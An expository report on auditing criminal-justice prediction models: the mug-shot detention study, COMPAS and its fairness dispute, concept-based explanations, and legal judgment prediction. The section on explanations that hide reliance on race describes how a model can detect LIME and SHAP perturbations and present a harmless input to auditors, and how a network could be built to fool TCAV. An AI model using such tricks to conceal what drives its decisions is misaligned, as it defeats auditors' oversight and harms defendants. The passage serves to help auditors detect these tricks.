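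The raters also disagreed a good deal about who was well-groomed. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.77 for skin tone in a separate check. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each photograph in their main test set, and two independent averages of that size would correlate at about 0.64. The averages are usable, though the noise in them probably makes the link with detention look weaker than it is. An auditor who asked only one person to label the photographs would have measured grooming very poorly.

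### Finding a second feature

To find another feature, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. They matched each detained defendant with a released one who was equally well-groomed and had a similar skin tone, so that grooming no longer helped to predict detention. They then trained a new network on these matched defendants and used it to morph faces. They could not subtract grooming from the direction of morphing because they had no grooming ratings for synthetic faces. A model could estimate the ratings, but its average error was 0.63 points on the nine-point scale, and such errors would build up over hundreds of small steps.

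A new group of 52 workers looked at the new pairs of faces. About 22% of their comments described the faces with the lower predicted chance of detention as heavier, wider or rounder, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced". Ratings of real mug shots again matched the network's predictions. Some of the new pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age, so they did not completely isolate this feature.

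Both features also predicted judges' actual decisions. Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants were more likely to go free, but the evidence is stronger for heavy-facedness. A one-standard-deviation increase in heavy-facedness was associated with a detention rate 2.8 percentage points lower, or about 2.6 points lower after the researchers controlled for the known features and grooming. The corresponding difference for grooming fell from 2.0 points to 1.0 after they controlled for the known features and heavy-facedness, and the smaller difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

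Adding the two new features raised the explained share of the variation in the network's predictions from 22.3% to 27.3%, so almost three-quarters is still unexplained. Some of the remainder is probably error, and some may come from parts of the photograph other than the face. For example, a few defendants appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits, perhaps because they were already in custody. A network that detected jumpsuits could predict detention well without revealing anything about how judges react to appearance.

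### Whether faces reveal risk

Judges might have a legitimate reason to notice appearance if it helped to predict rearrest. It did among released defendants, for whom a difference of 1 in the face-based prediction was associated with a difference of 0.61 in the rate of rearrest. The researchers therefore asked whether this was enough to explain how strongly defendants' faces predicted judges' decisions.

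They estimated risk from the charge, record and demographic variables. The rate of detention rose by 0.6103 for each unit of this estimated risk and by 0.6963 for each unit of the face-based prediction. If judges responded to the face only because it indicated risk, a unit of the face-based prediction would have to correspond to

0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.141

units of risk. The observed figure was 0.6127. On this arithmetic, risk could account for 0.6127 × 0.6103 = 0.374 of the 0.6963, or about 54% of the link between the face and detention. The test therefore suggests that judges relied on appearance more than risk would justify. It does not suggest that appearance had no connection with risk.

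The calculation has a gap, because nobody can observe whether the 23.3% of defendants in jail would have been arrested again if released. Perhaps the face was a better guide to risk in that group. For the average across all defendants to reach 1.141, the figure for the jailed group, *A*, would have to satisfy

0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × *A* = 1.141

which gives *A* = 2.88, almost five times the figure for released defendants. It would mean that rearrest rates differed by 59 percentage points between jailed people with average scores for the top and bottom quarters of the face-based prediction. The difference between people arrested for felonies and for less serious crimes was 7.8 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider an effect of that size implausible and tentatively conclude that judges were making errors.

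Their test covers only rearrest, but the law also allows judges to consider whether a defendant will flee. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police may be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way. Finally, the calculation assumes that judges would respond to risk they saw in a face as strongly as they respond to risk in the record. If judges responded almost twice as strongly to risk in a face, risk could explain the whole link.

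The test also depends on which norm applies. Ludwig and Mullainathan ask only whether judges' use of faces is consistent with predicting risk, and they acknowledge that one could argue using a face is never ethical. Under that stricter norm, judges would be wrong to rely on grooming even if it predicted rearrest perfectly.

### What remains unproven about causes

None of this establishes that judges react to grooming or to the shape of a face. One alternative explanation is that defendants differ in their ability to pay bail. The study counted defendants as released if the judge let them go without payment or if they paid their bail within three days. Someone who could not afford bail therefore counted as detained even if the judge had meant to allow release. If poorer defendants looked less well-groomed, grooming would predict detention even if it did not influence any judge.

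The researchers tried to rule out poverty, poor mental health and drug problems as explanations, and the links between the two features and detention remained. But they measured poverty and mental health by asking workers to judge them from the mug shots, and drug problems by whether the arrest was for drugs. These are weak substitutes for a defendant's bank balance or medical history. The main regressions also don't hold the charge and criminal record constant, so part of the difference in detention between well-groomed and untidy defendants may come from differences in their cases.

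An experiment with random assignment avoids these problems. The researchers morphed synthetic mug shots to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and gave each a randomly chosen charge and criminal record. Online workers then chose which of two defendants they would detain if they were the judge. They were more likely to detain defendants with worse charges and records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They were also more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. These effects were as large as moving a defendant up the ranking of rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively.

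This is the same kind of test as changing one word in a medical question, except that it measures what people rely on. It shows that appearance can influence such decisions even when it has no link to the case. The test does not show that appearance influences judges, who have training, hear from lawyers and see the defendant in person. Morphing the mug shots to change grooming may also have changed some other aspect of appearance.

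People who know the courts did not expect the findings. The researchers asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but no aspect of appearance except race. After looking at pairs of mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about whom judges had detained were about as accurate as the network's. Combining the two explained about twice as much of the judges' decisions as either alone, so the staff and the network mostly used different information. No judges took part, so the study doesn't show whether judges are aware of the pattern.

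Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest ways to test for causation in real courts. In Chicago, some defendants appear on a screen while everyone else is in the courtroom, and researchers could vary the size of the screen. They could also help some defendants tidy their appearance before a hearing. Neither proposal appears to have led to a published experiment.

The only replication so far seems to be the researchers' own. When they analysed the 19,009 cases they had set aside, the main results were similar, although a few coefficients for known features changed. This makes it unlikely that they found the pattern by trying many models on the same data. But these cases came from the same county, and the researchers defined detention in the same way, so any problem with bail or the photographs would have carried over. Results may differ in other courts. The data are public, so other researchers could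 check the analysis.

### Human decisions and human norms

The mug shot study shows why agreement with human decisions is a poor test of whether a model follows human norms. Suppose a court has four equally large groups of defendants, and judges detain them at the following rates:

| | Well-groomed | Untidy |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 20% |
| High risk | 40% | 60% |

One model uses both risk and grooming and reproduces these rates exactly. Another uses only risk and predicts 15% for everyone at low risk and 50% for everyone at high risk. The first model predicts judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.74, and the second with an AUC of 0.70. A developer who chose the model that best matched the judges would choose the one that violates the norm.

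A model trained on judges' decisions copies only some of what judges do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used a model of judges' decisions and concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were a signal. In a separate paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan write that judges vary greatly in how they treat the same type of defendant. Training on thousands of cases averages out much of this variation, such as the effect of one judge's mood on one day. But if many judges are harsher on untidy defendants, averaging preserves that tendency, and the model may apply it more consistently than any judge would.

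The same problem can arise with race. Among defendants of the same sex, age and recorded race, judges detained those with the darkest skin 10.6 percentage points more often than those with the lightest. The network's predictions differed by 4.4 points across the same range, although its only input was a photograph. It had learned part of a disparity that violates the norm of equal treatment, and a model that predicted the judges' decisions more accurately might have learned more of it.

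In medicine, a written standard can reveal a gap between practice and the norm, as the retinopathy scale did when Storås and Sundgaard compared their network with it. The law on pretrial detention lists the factors a judge should consider but doesn't give them exact weights, so it is tempting to use past decisions as the standard instead.

Legal standards can also change after the decisions in a dataset were made. *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2025) describes a North Carolina law whose main rules on release took effect on 1 December 2025. Officials must now consider a defendant's housing situation and whole criminal history, whereas the old law referred to convictions. For violent offences, they must start from a presumption against release. A model that perfectly matched the decisions of 2017 to 2020 would therefore not follow the current rules. The new law may also make grooming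 harder to interpret. If homeless defendants tend to look less tidy, an untidy appearance could be a proxy for housing, which judges must now consider.

The law also gives judges less freedom in some cases. The Mecklenburg sheriff objected that it undermines the discretion of judicial officials, according to Axios' *Iryna's Law will lead to dangerous Mecklenburg jail overcrowding, sheriff warns* (2025). Limiting discretion gives appearance less chance to affect a decision, but it can also lead to the detention of people who pose little risk. If grooming then had less influence on decisions, that would not mean they followed risk more closely.

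Officials must also make written findings when they authorise the release of defendants subject to the new conditions, according to the law's official summary, North Carolina General Assembly's *H307* (2025). Auditors could compare these findings with the features that predict release. But the requirement does not cover decisions to detain, and a judge who does not realise they are reacting to a defendant's face would not mention it.

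## COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

American courts and corrections departments use COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It uses answers to a questionnaire and information from a criminal file, so its inputs already have names, such as "age at first arrest". An auditor still has to learn how much each input affects the score, what it may stand in for, and what the score actually predicts.

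### How COMPAS produces a score

Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in the late 1990s. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes one score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of a violent one. The general score draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. The violent score is a weighted sum:

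violent risk = −*w*₁(age) − *w*₂(age at first arrest) + *w*₃(history of violence) + *w*₄(vocational and educational problems) + *w*₅(history of noncompliance)

The company keeps the weights secret. The software compares the weighted sum with those of a norm group of other offenders and reports a score from 1 to 10, where 8 or more counts as high. A score of 8 means a person looks riskier than about 70% of the norm group. The score does not give the probability that the person will reoffend. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 in the studies the guide lists.

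An example in the guide shows how much age matters. A 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, scores 3. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would score 8. The formula does not include race. It also leaves out the current offence, because the company found that it did not help to predict violence in general. The law requires a court to weigh the current offence when it sets a sentence, so a judge who followed the score alone would omit a required concept.

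The violent score resembles a hand-built concept bottleneck model, since answers to questions determine named scales, which are then used to calculate the score. As with the knee model, a scale may not measure what its name suggests. The guide compares COMPAS scales with matching ones from the LSI-R, a rival questionnaire, and presents the correlations as very strong evidence that the names are right. The correlation was 0.51 for the vocation/education scales and 0.48 for the criminal associates scales. Scales with a correlation of 0.51 share only about a quarter of their variation, so a defendant could have serious problems at work according to one questionnaire and few according to the other.

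The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS to assess people from intake onwards, and the results influence which programmes they enter and how officers supervise them. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, based its newer pretrial score on data from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School (2019). All of them had been released before trial, so the data contained no outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail. Equivant also sells a revised questionnaire, COMPAS-R, which grew out of one that practitioners had used for 25 years, according to its *Behind-the-Scenes*. The revision has fewer questions and adds up points in a way that Equivant calls transparent. If auditors can see the points, they can tell from the scoring sheet how much the score relies on each input.

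### What the law lets a court consider

The best-known ruling on COMPAS scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to due process because he could not check the secret formula, the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took gender into account.

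The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that gives a judge a score must warn that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups, that some studies have found racial disparities, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that the company did not design it for sentencing.

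These limits concern how much weight a judge gives the score, which is hard to observe. The trial judge listed the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation, and later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. Both statements could be true if Loomis's record was enough by itself to justify the sentence, but the court had only the judge's word that the tools made no difference.

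A concept-based check could help a court determine how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said that COMPAS counts gender as a risk factor. The state said that it scores everyone alike and then ranks each person against others of the same sex. The court did not settle which was true, and held that using gender makes the predictions more accurate. Yet the two methods have opposite effects on a man and a woman with identical answers. The man scores higher if being male adds points, but the woman scores higher if the software ranks each of them against their own sex and women's raw results tend to be lower.

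The evidence favours the state's account. In the guide, the default norm group is the same sex as the defendant. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also analysed Florida defendants with no new offence on record. Among them, men had about 25% lower odds of scoring above 4 than women with the same race, age, number of prior offences and class of charge. Someone with access to the software could have answered the question directly by changing only the sex on a form and comparing the scores.

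Rules differ between states. In 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing. New York, according to the guide, did not allow pretrial tools to use age, gender or marital status. The score of the man in the guide's example would therefore depend on a concept that was accepted at sentencing in Wisconsin but forbidden in a New York bail hearing.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies other tools that help police or prosecutors assess the risk of reoffending as "high-risk", along with tools that help judges apply the law to facts. It sets requirements for high-risk tools on data quality, documentation and human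 oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Whether the European ban would cover a score like COMPAS is arguable, because the score combines official records with answers about friends, work and schooling. Like the Wisconsin rule, the ban depends on how much a concept counts and not only on whether it appears, so a court would need some way to measure how much the score relies on a concept before applying the ban.

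### Concepts in a network trained on COMPAS data

A concept-based check adds little for a weighted sum with known weights, since the weights already show how much the score relies on each input. It could add more for a neural network, which may combine permitted inputs into something not on the questionnaire, such as a stand-in for race. Chouldechova's figures suggest that this problem exists even for COMPAS. Among the Florida defendants with no new offence on record, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and class of charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. The remaining difference may come from other answers, such as those about work or friends, or from patterns that the adjustment missed.

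Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, looked for such combinations. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS data, which covers nearly 19,000 defendants, to predict new offences. The network is a separate model and not a copy of COMPAS, and the researchers agree that it is more complex than the task needs. Their method finds concepts without anyone naming them in advance:

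1. Record the activations *φ* of one layer for every defendant and collect them in a matrix Φ, with one column per person. Factor it as Φ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, a singular value decomposition. The columns of *U* are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.
2. For each direction *u*, multiply a person's activation along it by the rate at which the output changes along it, and average over people: *g* = mean[(*u* · ∇*h*)(*u* · *φ*)]. Rank the directions by this average instead of by variation, because a network may encode something strongly and not use it.
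3. Take the people with the highest values along each top direction and group them by similarity. If they form separate clusters, make a new vector for each cluster.

Graziani and colleagues reported the top three concepts but did not name them. The number of prior arrests weighed heavily in all three, age in one, and the length of previous detentions in the other two. When the researchers applied the method to photographs, all 30 people who looked at the results could label what they saw, but nobody did this with the results for defendants.

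To measure faithfulness, the researchers converted the concepts back into importance scores for the individual inputs and tested these scores on a public benchmark. The benchmark slightly alters the inputs ranked as important, and then those ranked as unimportant. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

| Method | Change from important inputs (higher is better) | Change from unimportant inputs (lower is better) |
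|---|---|---|
| Concept discovery | 0.268 | 0.0026 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.324 | 0.106 |
| SHAP | 0.274 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.232 | 0.247 |

Graziani and colleagues claim an advantage over gradient-based methods, but SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, did better at identifying important inputs. The concept method is clearly better only at identifying unimportant inputs. Graziani and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's online leaderboard. The test covers only the ranking of inputs, so a good score does not show that the three concepts are meaningful units in the network.

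The concepts are hard to judge against a norm because they mix inputs that the law treats separately. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one for age and one for the number of arrests, both scaled to have mean 0 and the same spread, and that older people tend to have more arrests. The decomposition then always returns two directions, the sum of age and arrests and the difference between them. If the network's output rises with arrests and falls at the same rate with age, it depends only on the difference, so the discovered concept is "many arrests for one's age".

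A judge might find a concept that combines age and arrests sensible, but a rule that permits the use of arrests and forbids the use of age doesn't settle whether the model may use the combination. The auditor has to separate the two inputs again, and could have tested them from the start by changing one at a time. The discovered concepts would be more useful if an auditor checked whether any of them correlated with race, since a rule could apply to that. Graziani and colleagues did not report such a test.

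### When reoffending means a new arrest

COMPAS became famous through a dispute about its errors. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the rating was equally accurate for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk people in each reoffended. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova proved that they had to occur together. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, then FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR). In the Florida data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for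 white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the FPR would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No tool can therefore equalise all three rates while *p* differs.

Both sides took *p* from official records. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts some innocent people as reoffenders and misses every crime that leads to no arrest. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, and warns that tests of fairness may mislead if police catch offenders in one group more often. Jacobs and Wallach note that comparing COMPAS with other risk tools would not expose the problem, because tools that share the same measure will tend to agree.

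An invented example shows the effect on a model. Two groups of 1,000 people behave identically. Half of each group have committed an earlier offence. Within two years, 60% of those people will offend again, and 20% of the others will offend for the first time. But police arrest 60% of offenders in group A and only 30% in group B, both for earlier offences and for new ones. The model's only input is whether a person has an earlier arrest, which is an accepted ground for a prediction. Trained on both groups together, it predicts a 30% chance of a new arrest for people with an earlier arrest and a 14.5% chance for people without one.

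| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with an earlier arrest (high risk) | 300 | 150 |
| People with a new arrest | 240 | 120 |
| Average predicted risk | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| High-risk people who do not reoffend | 120 | 60 |

The model rates twice as many people as high risk in group A as in the other group, although both groups offend at the same rate and the model has no information about who belongs to which. People who will never offend again are also twice as likely to get a high-risk rating if they are in group A.

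An auditor who compared the predictions with recorded arrests would wrongly conclude that the model's prediction of 30% for high-risk people is too low for group A and too high for group B. Police rearrest 36% of high-risk people in group A and 18% in group B, but 60% in both groups reoffend. A developer might try to fix the apparent mismatch by adding neighbourhood to the model. If the two groups live in different places, the average predicted risk becomes 24% for group A and 12% for group B. The model would then predict arrests more accurately, but its predictions would be further from people's actual behaviour.

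A concept-based check would pass the original model under any norm that permits the use of a criminal record, because the model relies only on earlier arrests and contains no concept of race to find or erase. The fault is in the outcome the model learned to predict, which a list of required and forbidden concepts does not cover. Some of the Michigan studies in the guide counted convictions instead of arrests, which removes some false arrests but still misses unsolved crimes. In the Florida data, nobody knows how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from differences in offending and how much from policing.

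### Explanations that hide reliance on race

A developer can also manipulate an explanation to hide how a model makes decisions. LIME and SHAP, the two most common ways of ranking inputs by importance, alter a person's data and record how the output changes. Many of the altered records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 past arrests, do not resemble any real defendant. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to exploit this, using COMPAS data as one of their test cases. They trained a detector to recognise altered records, then built a model that used race to classify real defendants but switched to a harmless input whenever the detector reported an altered record. An auditor who relied on LIME or SHAP could see the harmless input ranked as most important, even though the model classified real defendants by race.

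*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites this work along with several similar results and concludes that no explanation method applied after training can certify that a model reasons fairly. It argues that fairness of reasoning depends on what would happen if a person's race were different, and that observed data cannot show this without assumptions about causes.

Concept activation vectors avoid this trick because they use activations from real records, so there are no strange inputs to detect. But a dishonest developer could still hide a network's use of race. Suppose the network has an internal unit *r* that is 1 for Black defendants and −1 for white ones. As *r* rises from −1 to 1, the network adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk, along a curve that is steep near zero and almost flat at both ends. It also subtracts 0.1 points for each unit of *r*. The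 derivative along *r* is then about −0.1 points for every real defendant, so the TCAV score would be 0. An auditor would take this to mean that being Black lowers the predicted risk, although changing *r* from −1 to 1 raises it by 19.8 points.

The auditor could expose this network by switching *r* to its other value and observing the output, instead of measuring the slope. That requires access to the network's activations, and Northpointe would not disclose even the weights of its formula. An auditor without access can still submit pairs of realistic records that differ only in race, or in something closely tied to it, such as neighbourhood. A detector of altered records is of little use against these pairs, because the records could belong to real people. Concept-based explanations are therefore safer than LIME and SHAP against one known attack, but most of the protection against dishonest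 developers comes from changing a concept and observing the result.

### Language models and decisions about defendants

Language models can process a whole case file, including descriptions that no questionnaire covers, so the factors that influence their output are harder to list in advance than those used by COMPAS. Little research has looked inside these models for the concepts behind their advice on bail, sentencing or parole. The closest evidence comes from Ahsan and Wallace's work on hospital notes, where a unit in Gemma 2 associated with race also responded to mentions of incarceration and the police. This is a reason to test the same model on criminal cases.

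The methods would carry over without much change. Researchers could take real bail files, change only the defendant's race, and record how often the model's advice changes, then look for the internal units responsible. Choosing a norm would be harder than in medicine, because a concept such as unemployment may be lawful to consider when a court sets the terms of supervision but improper when it sets the length of a sentence. The researchers would also have to avoid using rearrest to judge whether the model's advice was right, or police practice would affect their results as it affects those of COMPAS.

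## Court outcome predictors compared with lawyers' reasons

Courts publish the reasons for their rulings, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with the outcome and also compare the model with the court's written argument. Most of these comparisons use cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It is not a criminal court, but many of the complaints concern detention, ill-treatment or an unfair trial. A typical model reads the facts section of a judgment and predicts whether the court found a violation. Court staff write that section and finalise it only after the judges have decided, so its wording may hint at the result.

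Most of these studies compare passages of text or earlier cases instead of concepts, so they are not strictly concept-based checks. A marked passage, like a heatmap, shows where the evidence is but not what a reader took from it. But comparing a model's concepts with a lawyer's raises the same problems. An auditor still has to decide how much agreement to expect, and what to conclude when the model's reason is different but might be sound.

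### Cues without legal meaning

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on about 11,000 cases used features with no bearing on the law. In one data set, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were labelled "no violation" although the court had rejected them as inadmissible, on formal grounds, without deciding whether a violation had occurred. Almost all of these cases began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, and their paragraph numbers were lower than in other cases. A network could therefore recognise many "no violation" cases by the word "represented" or by small numbers.

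The networks relied on both cues. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation reversed the prediction. Removing paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered one network's F1 from 81 to 51. F1 measures accuracy out of 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

To find more cues, the researchers trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from single words and short phrases. An expert on the court then sorted the most predictive words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones, which took much less time than marking up whole judgments. The researchers trained new networks to minimise

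(error in predicting the outcome) − Σ λₖ × (error in predicting cue *k*)

where a probe tries to predict each cue. The second term pushes the network toward activations that do not encode the cue. The cues were the irrelevant words, the length of the facts section and the identity of the accused state.

This part of the study comes close to a concept-based check, because the accused state is a named concept that a judge must not base a ruling on. Removing this concept may also remove relevant facts, as with erasing age from a medical model, because some complaints, such as those about prison overcrowding, are typical of particular states.

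The researchers then compared the paragraphs that most influenced each network's prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs of a case, the researchers took the five most influential paragraphs and counted how many the expert had also marked.

| Prediction task | Random choice | Original network | All cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the court found any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
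| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| The same, with the invoked articles given | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |

Removing the cues increased the overlap on every task, and F1 changed by less than two points. But the expert had marked at most 50 cases for each test, and the standard errors were about three points. On the first task, the original network's overlap was barely better than chance. Even without the cues, more than half of the paragraphs that most influenced the networks were ones the expert had not marked.

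### The precedents behind a prediction

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, object that lawyers do not justify a decision by highlighting words. They compare the case with earlier ones. Valvoda and Cotterell therefore looked for the training cases that most influenced each prediction. The direct way would be to remove one training case, retrain the model and see how its predictions change, but with over 8,000 training cases this would take too long. They used an approximation called an influence function:

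influence(*z*, *z*′) = −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here *z* is a training case, *z*′ is a new case, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on a case with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the total training error. The result estimates how the error on the new case would change if the training case counted slightly more.

They compared these influences with two sets of precedents, the earlier cases that the judges cited and all earlier cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles. Within each set, they separated precedents that the judges applied, reaching the same outcome, from those the judges distinguished, reaching a different one.

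| Model | F1 | Correlation with all precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, trained on general text | 64 | 0.137 |
| Simple, trained on legal text | 67 | 0.157 |
| Joint, trained on general text | 66 | 0.084 |
| Joint, trained on legal text | 68 | 0.085 |

Only the joint models distinguish articles the court found were not violated from articles that nobody invoked. The most accurate of the four models agreed less with the judges than the least accurate one did, so accuracy was a poor guide to agreement. But four models are too few to show that accuracy and agreement conflict, and within each design, training on legal text increased both.

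The highest correlation for any type of precedent was 0.180, in the broad set. It may reflect little more than a model learning from cases about the same article with the same outcome, which a lawyer would hardly call reasoning from precedent. For the cases that judges cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013, but cited cases are so rare that even a model that ranked all of them first could not have scored much above 0.10. The result for distinguished precedents is more informative. No correlation exceeded 0.02 even in the broad set, although explaining why an apparently similar case should end differently is a large part of a lawyer's work.

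### Faithful fragments that a lawyer rejects

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, first corrected the labels. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in an older data set, only 652 were non-violations. A network they trained on a new, balanced set of 3,146 cases reached an F1 of 77. They then tested two methods that extract fragments of the text as the reasons for a prediction. MaRC hides as much of the text as it can while preserving the prediction. For each case, ISR chooses one of seven ways of scoring words.

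They measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the network stays confident when it receives only the fragments. Comprehensiveness is high if it loses confidence when it receives everything except the fragments. Let *p* be the network's probability for its original prediction. If *p* is highest for the whole text, the two measures are

sufficiency = [*p*(fragments) − *p*(blank)] / [*p*(whole) − *p*(blank)]

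comprehensiveness = [*p*(whole) − *p*(rest)] / [*p*(whole) − *p*(blank)]

Suppose a network gives a violation a probability of 0.9 from the whole text, 0.8 from the fragments alone, 0.6 from the rest of the text and 0.4 from a blank page. Sufficiency is then (0.8 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.8, and comprehensiveness is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
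| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Random fragments | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Only MaRC did well on both measures, but it had an advantage because it searches for fragments that score highly on almost the same quantities as these measures. In another test, Namazov and colleagues removed an equal share of words according to each method and retrained the network. ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best.

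Two lawyers then examined ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. The first lawyer marked the facts that supported the finding. The second saw only extracts from each case and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. MaRC's extracts did neither in seven cases, and ISR's did neither in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The first lawyer had chosen whole passages, which were sufficient far more often, although they contained less text in total than MaRC's extracts.

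Lawyers may have rejected the explanations because the network relies on text with no legal meaning, or because the extraction method cut a sensible reason into pieces. The study does not establish which, and the difference matters to an auditor. For the earlier network that relied on "represented", an explanation consisting of that one word would be faithful, and a lawyer would be right to reject it as a reason. The explanation would have exposed a fault in the network. A developer who chose whichever explanation method lawyers liked best might replace the method that exposed the fault with one that shows relevant-looking passages and hides the network's reliance on the word.

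### Artificial cases with known rules

When researchers write the legal rule themselves, they do not need a lawyer to say which reasons are correct. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993), the rule was an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

1. Be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. Have paid at least four of the last five contributions.
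3. Be married to the patient.
4. Not be absent from the United Kingdom.
5. Have no more than 3,000 pounds in capital.
6. Live within a set distance of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 cases, each described by 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly. When he varied the claimant's age while keeping every other condition satisfied, two of the three networks approved claimants of almost any age. None of the three used the distance condition.

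The networks could leave out two of the six conditions and still be accurate because a claimant who fails one condition usually fails others too. Half of the 2,400 cases were ineligible, and for each condition, 200 of these were built to fail it. Suppose a network applies only four conditions. It correctly rejects the 800 cases built to fail one of those four. Each of the remaining 400 ineligible cases has roughly an even chance of meeting any one of the four, so only about 400/2⁴ = 25 meet all four and are wrongly accepted. The network is then right in about 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or 99%.

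In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They also built separate test sets in which every condition except one was always satisfied, so that the answer depended on that condition alone. The table gives results for their simplest network. Guessing would score 50% on the distance condition.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on the distance condition |
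|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, often failing several conditions | 99.0% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 cases, often failing several conditions | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, failing at most one condition | 99.6% | 97.2% |

Better-chosen training data helped more than additional data, and accuracy on ordinary cases barely showed the difference. But the researchers could choose that data only because they already knew the rule.

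They found the same problem with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the answer, giving 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these were right 98 to 99% of the time on ordinary test cases. One condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, for example because that person was at fault. When this was the only condition not met, the most complex network still predicted a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. This is civil law, but criminal offences have a similar structure, since the prosecution must prove every element and a valid defence defeats the charge. A model that had not learned one element could predict guilt when that element is absent, yet still score well on typical cases.

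These experiments are fully concept-based checks, but like the tests with synthetic pictures, they work because someone knows the correct answer. Human rights cases are harder because a condition such as "necessary in a democratic society" is not a fact that an auditor can set to true or false.

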